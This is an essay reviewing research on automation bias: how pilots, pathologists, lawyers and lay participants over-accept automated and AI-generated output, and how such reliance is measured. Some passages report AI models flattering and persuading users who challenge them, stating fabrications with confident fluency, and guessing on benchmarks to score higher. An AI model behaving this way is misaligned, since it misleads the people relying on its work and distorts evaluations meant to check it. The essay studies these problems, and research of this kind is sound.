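# Automation bias in professional work: why finished AI output is often accepted with too little checking

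## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces, or to do nothing because it gave no prompt, when the evidence available to the person should have led to a different decision. Psychologists described it in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s, and researchers have since studied it in medicine, law and public administration. It is a bias because the mistakes lean towards whatever the system put forward.

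Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong output from the system. For example, a pharmacist dispenses the dose on the screen although the patient's chart rules it out. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, the pharmacist overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no warning appeared.

Several related terms are easy to confuse with automation bias. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. A complacent person can go for years without a mistake if the system happens to be right. Reliance means acting on the system's output, which an observer can see and count, whereas trust is an attitude. A nurse may distrust a piece of software but follow it anyway because overriding it takes six clicks. Over-reliance is following output that is wrong, and under-reliance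 is rejecting output that is right.

Researchers define automation bias in slightly different ways. Romeo and Conti (2025), in their review *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, treat it as the tendency to over-rely on automated recommendations. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, describe a "weak" form, in which a person acts on a system's cues, or on the absence of cues, without consulting available evidence. By this definition, someone can show the bias and still get the right answer. Wrong answers are much easier to score than missing checks, so in most experiments researchers count bad outcomes and infer the lack of checking.

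### The cockpit experiments

The term comes from Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, American psychologists who worked with NASA's Ames Research Center. Safety agencies and the aviation industry had traced many accidents to human error and responded by automating more of the cockpit. Computers calculated fuel-efficient routes, navigated and checked for faults. Mosier and Skitka suspected that these aids would remove some errors and introduce others.

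Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known test of automation bias in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that matches it in design and results. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. The screen had four parts. In one, the student used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, which took constant attention. Another showed a map, and the student had to press a button on passing each waypoint. A third showed four gauges, and the student had to press a button whenever a needle entered a red zone. For half of the students, the fourth part displayed messages from an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The other half had no aid and had to watch the map and gauges for themselves.

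Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters told the students in advance that the aid was not completely reliable and that the map and gauges were always accurate, so it was clear what to do when the aid disagreed with them. Checking required only a glance at another corner of the screen.

Of the six events that the aid failed to announce, students with the aid missed 2.44 on average (about 41%), and students without it missed 0.18 (about 3%). (The NASA report gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65% in one place, but its averages imply 59%, which agrees with the published 41% miss rate.) The scoring was lenient because any response, even the wrong one, counted as having noticed the event. On the six events with a wrong instruction, students followed it 3.92 times on average, or 65% of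 the time. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

Even so, the aid improved overall performance. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of 100 events on average, against 83.68 for those without it. Based on figures in the NASA report, students with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The net gain of five is real, but it obscures a group of errors that the unaided students hardly ever made.

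The students underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they guessed that it announced 81% of events and that 82% of its instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94% for both. They still followed it when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate. An experimenter who had asked only about trust would have underestimated how much they relied on the aid.

The 41% figure for missed events can be compared with the results of a group that faced the same six events without an aid. The 65% figure for following wrong instructions has no such comparison, because people without an aid have no instruction to follow, and no group received the same wrong instructions from a human co-pilot. The experiment shows that students often follow a machine's bad advice, but it leaves open whether they would have followed a person's bad advice just as often.

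Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported that trials with qualified pilots gave results similar to those from laboratory studies of students. Pilots flew a simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, during which the alerting system displayed a false engine-fire message. Although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire, nearly all of them shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. In a separate experiment, 25% of the pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of the crews whose equipment sensed faults automatically.

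Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, found that airline pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. If this is also true of other professionals, asking them how carefully they check is a poor way to find out.

### Where attention goes

People sometimes follow an instruction that a gauge in plain view contradicts. An early explanation was that they use the aid as a shortcut in judgement, letting its cue replace a search they would otherwise have to make. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and argued that this explanation was incomplete. Researchers had mostly studied complacency as a failure of monitoring and automation bias as a separate failure of decision-making. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that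 attention is central to both.

They found that complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. People then neglect the automated task because something else seems to be looking after it. Automation bias depends on similar processes. A person who does not look at a gauge cannot weigh its reading against the automated aid's message, so what looks like a bad decision may result from a failure to look at the evidence. The strength of the effect depends on the person, the situation and the system together, which is one reason to expect different rates in different workplaces.

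Skitka's simulator fits this description well, with a continuous joystick task and gauges that needed only an occasional look. However, the aided students' tracking did not differ measurably from that of the unaided students, though it should have improved if they had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick. The aided students also rated the session as just as hard. They may have used the attention they saved to read the aid's messages, or their attention may have lapsed. The experiment did not record where anyone was looking, so its results cannot show which happened.

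Parasuraman and Manzey also concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. Some training may still reduce it. Skitka ran a second simulator study with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. A second crew member made no difference to the number of errors, and neither did telling students to verify every instruction or adding the word "Verify" to each message. But students who had heard an explanation of the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average (43%), against 3.84 for students with the ordinary training. Their omission errors did not fall. This makes some sense on the attention account, because a warning can change what people do with an instruction they have noticed but doesn't help them notice an unannounced event.

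### From alarms to finished drafts

The aids in these experiments gave an alarm or a one-line instruction, and most of the medical systems studied later gave a category, a risk score or a recommendation. General-purpose AI systems, which can handle many kinds of task, produce whole pieces of work. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by early 2026. A lawyer who asks one of them whether a tenant can end a lease early gets a four-page memo with a conclusion, an argument and citations, rather than a flag on a clause.

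That memo is a draft, meaning a complete piece of work (a memo, letter, report or code change) that someone else will review and adopt. The lawyer is its reviewer, the professional who decides whether to adopt it and answers for it afterwards. Her position differs from that of Skitka's students in several ways, most of which make checking harder.

Omissions are harder to notice in a memo than in the cockpit. When the cockpit aid missed an event, anyone who looked could still see the needle in the red zone. If a memo leaves out the notice period, nothing on the page shows that it is missing, so the reviewer has to know or suspect that it belongs there.

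The evidence is also no longer independent of the aid. The gauges were a separate source, so a disagreement between gauge and aid could reveal an error. The reasons in a generated memo come from the same system as its conclusion, so the two can agree and both be wrong. To check the memo, the lawyer has to open the lease and the statute. The verification cost, meaning the time and effort needed to find out whether output is right, rises from a glance to perhaps an hour.

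A pilot who reads the gauges has an independent view of the engine, but a reviewer who starts from a finished draft may never form a view of her own to compare with it. This is a problem for researchers as well as for lawyers, because one of the most careful measures of automation bias requires a record of what the person thought first.

A draft is rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. It may contain forty statements, one of which is false. If a reviewer fixes two clumsy sentences but misses the false statement, whether they "accepted" the draft depends on how the researcher defines acceptance.

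Romeo and Conti point out that earlier reviews dealt with traditional computer aids and that research on modern AI at work is still limited. The older findings are still a good guide to the mistakes people can make with a machine's output. But their percentages come from particular aids, tasks and error rates, so they are much less reliable for predicting what happens with generated drafts.

### Counting the errors

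The most direct method, used in the simulator studies, is to make the system fail on purpose and count how often people go along with it, ideally alongside a group that works without the system. Because this method compares groups, it cannot show whether a particular person who gave a wrong answer would have answered correctly without the system.

Medical researchers measure automation bias by recording each person's judgement first without the system and then with it. A harmful switch, or "negative consultation" in the medical literature, occurs when a person gives up their own correct judgement for the system's wrong one. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates in view. They found a harmful switch rate of about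 7% and noted that earlier medical studies had found rates between 6% and 11%. The AI improved the experts' performance overall.

For numerical judgements there is also the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards a recommendation. If I is the first estimate, A the advice and F the final estimate, then

weight of advice = (F − I) / (A − I)

A pathologist who first estimates 40%, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has moved 10 of the 20 points towards the advice, so her weight of advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved about 30% of the way towards advice on average, and a study of general practitioners who moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's assessment of cancer risk. The tasks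 and people differed, so the gap between those figures is poor evidence that people give more weight to machines than to human advisers. More importantly, the weight of advice measures only reliance. Moving halfway towards honest, independent advice is generally sensible, and the formula gives 0.5 whether the advice was right or wrong.

The harmful switch is the measure closest to the definition of automation bias, but published rates are easy to misread. In a hypothetical example, a reviewer decides 200 cases with an AI's help, and the AI is wrong in 40 of them.

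| AI's answer | Reviewer's answer alone | Cases | Right in the end, with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 18 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 24 |
| Right | Right | 120 | 120 |
| **All cases** | | **200** | **162** |

Among the 40 cases where the AI is wrong, the reviewer alone would have been right in 30. In 12 of those 30, she switches to the AI's wrong answer. These harmful switches occur in 40% of the cases where one was possible and in 6% of all cases. A newspaper could cite the 40% figure as proof that professionals let AI override their judgement, and the 6% figure as proof that the problem hardly exists.

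In the other 160 cases the AI is right. The reviewer alone would have been wrong in 40 of these, and the AI corrects her in 24. Her accuracy across all 200 cases rises from 150 correct (75%) to 162 (81%). As in the simulator, she gains overall despite automation bias. Her accuracy is one percentage point above the AI's own 80%, but well below the 95% she would reach if she always knew which of the two answers to keep.

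The remaining loss comes from the 12 times she followed the AI to a wrong answer and the 16 times she kept her own wrong answer when the AI was correct, so she both over-relied and under-relied on the AI in the same job. Anyone who counts only the 12 will tell her to be more sceptical, which might well lead her to miss some of the 24 corrections.

The choice of denominator also affects comparisons over time. Suppose the AI improves and is wrong in only 20 cases, the reviewer would have been right alone in 15 of them, and she switches in six. Harmful switches have fallen from 6% to 3% of all cases, which looks like better checking. She is still switching in 40% of the cases where it could do harm, so her checking has not improved at all. (Whether people check worse when errors become rare is a separate question, which belongs with time pressure and volume.)

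Published figures also differ in what they are divided by. The 65% from the flight simulator is a share of the six wrong instructions. As a share of all 100 events it would be about 4%, which is below the 7% that Rosbach and colleagues report for pathologists but does not show that the students were more careful. Another widely used figure, from a meta-analysis of medical decision aids, is that wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26% relative to unaided work. Because this is a relative increase, it is not comparable with either of the other figures. To interpret a rate of automation bias, one needs to know how many cases the researchers divided by and whether harm was possible in all of them.

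There are four main views on why a reviewer accepts a wrong draft, or whether she does so too often. If people defer to machines, she should check the same text less when she believes an AI wrote it than when she believes a person did. If a finished look is what lowers scrutiny, the supposed author should not matter, and a fluent memo from a junior colleague should get through just as easily. If checking less is a reasonable way to save effort, she should check less as verification takes more work and the system's record improves, and more when a mistake would do serious harm. If professionals trust AI too little, she should wrongly overrule it more often than she wrongly accepts its answer, as she did in 16 cases against 12, and the wrong overrulings should do more harm.

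## The view that people defer to machines more than to people

According to this view, a reviewer checks work less carefully because a machine did it. She reads a junior colleague's memo expecting mistakes, but reads an AI's memo much as she would read the result on a calculator. Because the view compares machines with people, evidence that people accept bad advice from an AI is not enough to support it.

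This view starts from a sound observation. For decades, office machines have been more reliable than people at narrow jobs. Spreadsheets add up columns correctly, and spell-checkers apply the same rule on page 90 as on page 1. Professionals learned not to check these tools, and the habit served them well. A generative system can give two different answers to the same question or cite a court case that doesn't exist, but it looks like one more of these machines. Someone who treats it like one will check its drafts too little without feeling careless.

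### Why people might go easier on a machine

Many people assume that machines are consistent and impartial. When they learn that a machine produced something, they infer that it is accurate and objective before they consider its content, a shortcut communication researchers call the machine heuristic. Automation researchers describe a more extreme belief, the perfect automation schema, that a machine will hardly ever fail, which people don't expect of a junior colleague.

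The expectation should also be easy to lose, since one visible error contradicts it. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reviews experiments by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to choose it, even over a human forecaster who did worse. A reviewer who never notices the errors in her AI drafts doesn't get this reason to lower her expectations.

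People also tend to put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone, which psychologists call social loafing. A reviewer may treat an AI system as a team member who has already done part of the job, including some of the checking, and feel less responsible for the result. Loafing would explain why the pairs in Skitka's second simulator study did no better than students working alone, but the pairs could also have done no better because both members trusted the aid. Loafing can explain extra deference to machines only if the reviewer regards the AI as an equal or a senior. When she supervises a junior colleague, she knows that she answers for the junior's mistakes, so she has less reason to assume that someone has already checked.

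Finally, the AI's answer may replace the person's own reasoning. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this cognitive surrender and define it as a tendency to defer judgement, effort and responsibility to the AI's output. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over one step but keeps thinking about the problem. An accountant who uses a calculator but notices that the total is ten times too large is offloading. If she surrendered to an AI instead, she would have no rough total of her own to compare with its answer, and might come to think of its reasoning as hers.

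Unlike the other two mechanisms, cognitive surrender doesn't require any belief about machines. A confident senior partner could have the same effect, but few people have one who will answer any question at any hour, and people can ask an AI without embarrassment.

### The same advice under two labels

Logg and colleagues made the best-known early case for this view. They pointed out that many earlier experiments had asked people to choose between an algorithm's judgement and their own. People discount nearly everyone's advice, so in such experiments a preference for their own opinion can look like distrust of machines. Logg and colleagues instead compared how people responded to advice from an algorithm and advice from another person.

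In their first experiment, 202 participants guessed the weight of a person in a photograph, saw some advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 people in an earlier study and one pound below the true weight. Some participants read that it was the average estimate of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because taking an average is a simple algorithm. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people.

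Logg and colleagues called this algorithm appreciation. They found it again when people forecast the chart positions of songs and when they predicted how attractive one person would find another. Researchers whom they asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment expected the opposite.

The extra weight did the participants no harm. The advice was almost exactly right, and even 0.45 is less than the 0.5 that Logg and colleagues give as a sensible weight for the advice of one randomly chosen person. The participants who thought the advice came from other people relied on it too little. So the experiment is good evidence that people prefer advice labelled as coming from a machine, but not of over-reliance.

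The preference was also weaker in two situations that resemble a reviewer's. It shrank when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as a reviewer does when she disagrees with a draft. It also shrank among people with expertise in forecasting. In the last experiment, national security professionals, who make forecasts regularly, relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and this under-reliance made them less accurate. They were the only working professionals in the experiments described in this section.

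Whether people defer to a machine also depends on what they know about its record. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, reanalysed experiments that had been used to claim that patients always prefer a human to an AI, and found that this was true only when the two had performed equally well in the past. When patients knew that the AI had the better record, they clearly preferred it. If people deferred to machines simply because they were machines, patients should have preferred the AI even when the records were equal.

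### Answers in place of reasoning

Shaw and Nave, of the Wharton School, tested a chatbot that explains its answers. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, using seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In a well-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

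In the first experiment, 359 people did the puzzles in a university laboratory. Of these, 121 worked alone and 238 had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, and briefly explain each answer.

Participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Across all puzzles, including those on which they never opened the chat, participants with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it had the right answer and 31.5% when it had the wrong one. The group without a chatbot solved 45.8%.

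The 79.8% figure may overstate how often participants deferred to the chatbot, because many people would have given the same wrong answers without it. The fall in accuracy is a better guide to the harm. Accuracy dropped by 14.3 percentage points when the chatbot was wrong. The wrong answers could only affect participants who had opened the chat, which they did on 52.8% of those puzzles, so the implied drop where they opened it is about 27 points. If these participants would otherwise have solved 46% of those puzzles, like the group without a chatbot, the wrong answers made them miss about six in ten of the puzzles they would have got right. This is a rough estimate, and the share would be higher if people mostly opened the chat when they were stuck.

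Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence, which averaged 77.0 out of 100 with it and 65.3 without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose. This is worrying for anyone who reviews drafts, because doubt often prompts people to check.

Participants who did better on a short test of fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems) were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers. Those who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, used the chat less and solved more of the puzzles that the chatbot got wrong. However, once they had opened the chat, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers. Participants who trusted AI more used the chat more and followed more of its wrong answers.

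In the second experiment, 170 of 485 participants opened the chat at most once, and their accuracy did not differ measurably between puzzles with right and wrong AI answers. They scored no higher on the intelligence test than the other participants, but they trusted AI less. So about a third of the sample hardly deferred to the AI, mostly because they rarely or never consulted it.

The large gap between puzzles with right and wrong AI answers reappeared in both later experiments. One set a time limit, and the other paid for correct answers and told people how they had done. These repetitions are useful, but the same team ran them using the same seven puzzles.

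The label "surrender" also covers too much. Shaw and Nave apply it whenever a person consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer. Across the three experiments, people did so in 73.2% of the cases where they consulted it and it was wrong. The experiments did not record how people reached their decisions, so a participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts the same as one who copied the answer without reading the explanation. Only the second fits Shaw and Nave's definition of surrender, and a reviewer would need different help in each case.

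### Giving up on "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still decline to answer a question when they can't tell whether an AI's answer is right. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. All participants could leave a question blank or write that they didn't know. Some could also see answers from the AI model Step 3.5 Flash, which were nearly always wrong.

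The table gives the share of questions that participants declined to answer when they had no money at stake.

| Experiment | How the AI's answer appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | Live, on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | Recorded, on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | Recorded, on request | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | Recorded, on request | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Recorded, shown automatically | 35% | 1% |

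Experiment 1b directly replicated 1a, in which the AI tool had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. The share of people who declined to answer without AI varied widely across experiments, perhaps because rating their confidence in Experiment 2 encouraged participants to guess. The AI had a large effect every time. Marcoccia and colleagues also tried small rewards for right answers and penalties for wrong ones, but participants with AI still declined no more than 8% of the questions.

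Participants with AI answered more questions but got fewer right. When no money was at stake, they answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for those without AI. The AI must therefore have replaced some right answers with wrong ones, as well as supplying answers to questions that participants would otherwise have left blank. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rating was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without.

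The main limit of these experiments is that Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose questions that the AI got wrong. If the AI had been reliable, a fall in "I don't know" answers could have been a sensible use of a good tool, and they wanted to rule that out. But participants used to better assistants might still reasonably have expected a correct answer. Nobody warned them that this model was bad at film details, and several stronger models that Marcoccia and colleagues checked were often right on all but the hardest question. Marcoccia and colleagues say they don't know whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the AI were usually right.

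They also find it striking that people relied so heavily on the AI, because people usually move only about a third of the way towards advice. But that figure comes from studies in which people had their own estimate to defend. Participants who had no idea what colour the uniform was would probably have taken a friend's word for it too, but none of the five experiments included advice from a friend.

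### Assistants that are always wrong

If people defer to machines because they expect them to be right, experience might correct that expectation. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser and answered those five again. In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. On the fifth question it always disagreed with the participant.

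When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% adopted the model's answer on the fifth question if the model had been right all four times before, and 61% did if it had been wrong all four times. Without this feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%. Participants had little confidence in their own answers to these questions, so the third experiment used as its fifth question the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Without feedback, a model that had been wrong every time still led 48% of participants to abandon their correct answer, compared with 38% for a model that had been right every time. That difference could easily be due to chance.

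Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high reliance on AI and reduce it only when they see proof of errors. This fits the machine heuristic well. It is a problem for reviewers because that proof may come late or never. For example, someone who adopts a legal memo may not learn of a mistake in it until two years later.

The fourth experiment included human advisers, who were other participants from the same online panel. People gave the language model's answer after 83% of their conversations with it, and the human adviser's answer after 65% of their conversations with one. Both figures include conversations in which the person and the adviser had agreed from the start. When they disagreed in the first conversation, the figures were 83% for the model and 50% for the human adviser.

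This is less direct support for the view than it appears, because the human and AI advisers also differed in other ways. Jones and colleagues told the human advisers which answer to defend, and 48% of the time it was not the adviser's original answer. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers'. When the assigned answer was true, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. A well-informed colleague might have closed much of the gap.

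Two other results count against the idea that people respond mainly to the source. In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues introduced every conversation partner as "an advisor", and about half of the people who talked to a human thought it was an AI. They were persuaded about as often (51%) as those who recognised a human (47%). The third experiment included a one-line hint labelled "LLM Assistant" that gave no reasons. It persuaded 17% of participants on the fifth question, compared with 42% for a full conversation with an adviser whom the instructions did not identify as an AI. The AI label persuaded fairly few people without an argument, which suggests that much of the effect came from the text itself.

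One result does favour the view. The model's success rate on the last question was 90% when it had a perfect record and 55% when it had been right half of the time. For human advisers, the same difference in record made almost no difference (51% against 45%). Jones and colleagues suggest that people may see language models as more deterministic, so that past accuracy seems a better guide to the next answer. Another explanation they offer is that the human advisers explained even their correct answers badly.

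### From puzzles to professional work

The main objection to this view concerns its evidence, most of which comes from lay people doing puzzles and trivia, with little to lose and no professional duty to check. The researchers also made the AI wrong far more often than a professional would tolerate in a tool she used every day. Most importantly, neither Shaw and Nave nor Marcoccia and colleagues included a human adviser for comparison. Their experiments show that people rely heavily on AI, but not that people would have treated a person's answer differently.

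People who hold this view can reply that professionals are often lay people when they use AI. An employment lawyer who asks about a point of tax law has little more to check the answer against than someone trying to remember a film. Knowledge of the subject also did not protect people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues. Participants who rated themselves as more expert were more accurate at first but no harder to persuade, whereas those with a high need for cognition were harder to persuade. The result on expertise is limited evidence about professionals, because only 3% of the ratings were "advanced" and these people were not practising in the field.

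Similar mistakes by professionals can also support the reply, including those of the pilots who shut down a healthy engine and the pathology experts who gave up correct estimates. Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents Shaw and Nave's results as important for anyone who manages people, but this claim comes from the researchers' own school, and the three experiments did not test managers at work.

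The studies of pilots and pathologists show that professionals, not only lay people, over-rely on machines. They don't show that professionals defer to machines more than to people, because no one gave the participants the same bad advice from a colleague. Testing that would require professionals to review identical work labeled as coming from either an AI or a person. Some researchers have done this, with mixed results. The view depends on the AI label lowering scrutiny among people who know the work, and so far the results from national security forecasters are a reason to doubt that it does.

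## The view that a finished look lowers scrutiny, whoever produced the work

According to this view, a reviewer judges a draft by how finished it looks and pays little attention to who wrote it. A memo with numbered headings, smooth sentences and a firm conclusion looks finished, so she reads it once and signs it. She would do the same for a junior colleague who wrote that well, and she would hesitate over an AI draft full of blanks and half-sentences. AI matters because it gives every draft, even a bad one, a finished look within seconds.

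This would explain why the bare hint with an AI label persuaded so few people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues.

### Easy reading and good impressions

Processing fluency is how easily a person carries out a mental task, such as reading a sentence. Reber and Greifeneder (2017), in *Processing Fluency in Education*, explain that this feeling of ease is always available and takes no effort to consult. People therefore use it to answer harder questions, such as whether a statement is true. They notice that a text was easy to read but are poor at telling why, so they may think the ease came from the content when it came from the typeface.

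*Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth* describes an early test in which 229 students judged 32 on-screen statements of the form "City A is in Country B". They judged statements true more often when the text was in a colour that stood out well from the white background. The effect size, d, was only 0.13. This is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and a d of 0.2 is usually considered small.

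Another experiment more closely resembles reviewing. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although they know the Ark was Noah's. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, 7% of readers noticed the mistake when the question was in an easy font, and 40% did when the font was hard to read. Most readers given the easy font knew enough to catch the error but missed it because the sentence was so easy to read. The hard font also reduced correct answers to questions that contained no mistake.

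Printing drafts in a hard-to-read font is unlikely to make people review them better. In a well-known experiment, people solved more trick puzzles when the font was hard to read, but *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no benefit. FORRT's *Overcoming intuition*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated studies, lists another failure. The original effect on logical reasoning was 0.64, and a much larger repetition found −0.03. There is some evidence that fluency makes statements seem slightly truer, but little that it stops people from reasoning carefully.

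People may also have learned from experience to associate ease of reading with truth. In one experiment in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, training changed how often easy-to-read statements were true, and participants' preference for them reversed. Polish used to be a reasonable cue in professional work. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) points out that polished writing at least suggested that a researcher had spent time on the presentation, and that AI removes this signal. Reviewers could learn to ignore polish, but only if they found out which of the polished drafts they reviewed were wrong.

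The halo effect is a related bias in which a general impression affects judgements of particular qualities. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, showed 118 students one of two seven-minute interviews with the same Belgian college instructor. In one he was warm and flexible, and in the other he was cold and distrustful of his students. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold version found it irritating. Ratings of his mannerisms and accent followed the same pattern. When other students watched the interviews without sound, they rated his appearance and mannerisms almost equally in both, so his looks had not changed.

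Most of the students Nisbett and Wilson asked denied that liking the instructor had affected their ratings. Students who had seen the cold version believed the reverse, that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. A reviewer who is sure that good formatting doesn't influence her may be equally mistaken.

Nisbett and Wilson studied impressions of a person, so applying their finding to memos requires an inference. They also describe an earlier study by Landy and Sigall that is closer to the case of memos. Male students rated an essay higher when they believed that an attractive woman had written it, especially when the essay was poor, although they could have judged the essay in front of them on its merits. But the study varied the supposed author, so it is better evidence of a halo effect than of the influence of polished text.

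Studies of marking show that professionals judge work partly by its surface, but can correct for this to some extent. Reber and Greifeneder report that essays in legible handwriting have received better marks than less legible ones since at least 1929. In *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation*, 53 teachers marked compositions to which impartial experts had given 80%. The teachers let surface features affect the mark when they considered them fair to count, and ignored those they thought irrelevant. In other research, graders were less biased when it was obvious that legibility might influence them. These studies are about giving marks, which is a different task from finding false statements.

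### What a finished draft does to its reader

A rough draft of the memo about the tenant's lease would have shown the lawyer where to look, perhaps through an unfinished paragraph or a note to check a clause. The generated memo has a full paragraph under each heading, whether or not the system had anything reliable to put there.

Omissions can matter more than errors. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) reports that experts found no critical regulatory errors in AI-written documents intended for drug regulators. But the documents were unsuitable for submission because they left out key data, including the number of subjects in each group and results from control groups. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports similar omissions in a Yale study of clinical notes, where AI drafts often left out details such as how long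 a patient had had a symptom.

The memo's sentence about the notice period, which the system may have invented, reads like its sentence about the tenant's name, which the system copied from the lease. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies this as a reason errors are hard to detect. Language models present fabrications in the same fluent, often confident language as facts, so the tone doesn't help the reader decide which sentences to check.

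Professional formatting suggests expertise. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance* calls this expert mimicry and lists citations, structured answers and assertive phrasing among its forms. Such features can suggest that evidence exists without supplying it. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 real exchanges in which a chatbot had made a claim or recommendation that the user could check. A program detected language that invoked research, experts or some other outside authority in 31.9% of the answers, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The program sometimes flagged phrases that didn't really invoke an authority, but after a rough correction, such language was still about 16 times as common as web addresses.

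Finally, the memo gives reasons, and following them can feel like checking. Suppose it gives the lease's notice period as 60 days when it is 90, then correctly calculates that, with 60 days' notice, a letter sent on 1 March allows the tenant to leave on 30 April. The lawyer follows the calculation and finds no fault in it, but she can't discover the wrong notice period without checking the lease.

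Requarth's *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (2026) cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's observation that people's confidence depends on how coherent a story is, not on the quality or amount of evidence for it. It also describes a study in which estate agents valued properties after seeing listing prices that researchers had manipulated. The prices influenced the agents as much as they influenced students, but the agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property and their own judgement. The study tested the influence of prices, not of polished writing, so it shows only that experience doesn't reliably make people aware of what has influenced them.

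Asking the system to justify its output may not help either. Axios describes a Harvard study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to expose mistakes in a model's output. The more they pushed back, the more the model used persuasive techniques such as flattery.

### Why models write this way

AI-generated prose sounds confident partly because of how developers train models. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually refine it using human preferences. People choose the better of two answers to the same request, and developers train the model to write more like the chosen answers. Someone comparing two answers about tenancy law can quickly see which is clearer and more complete, but might need an hour to find out which is correct. If people tend to choose answers that sound complete and confident, the model will learn to sound that way even when it has little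 basis for its answer.

Dan Klein, a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-founder of an AI company, made a similar point to Axios. He said developers optimise for speed, user satisfaction, helpfulness and task completion, none of which is the same as truth. This is an expert's opinion, not a measurement of how much each goal contributes to confident prose.

Tests of ability can encourage the same habit. Many award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose a model can correctly answer 72 of 100 multiple-choice questions and can only guess at the other 28, which have four options each. If it leaves those blank, it scores 72. If it guesses, it gets seven of them right on average and scores 79, so it ranks above an equally capable model that leaves them blank. Its user gets 21 more wrong answers, which may look no different from the right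 ones. A penalty of a third of a point for each wrong answer would remove the advantage, because 21 penalties would cancel the seven points gained by guessing.

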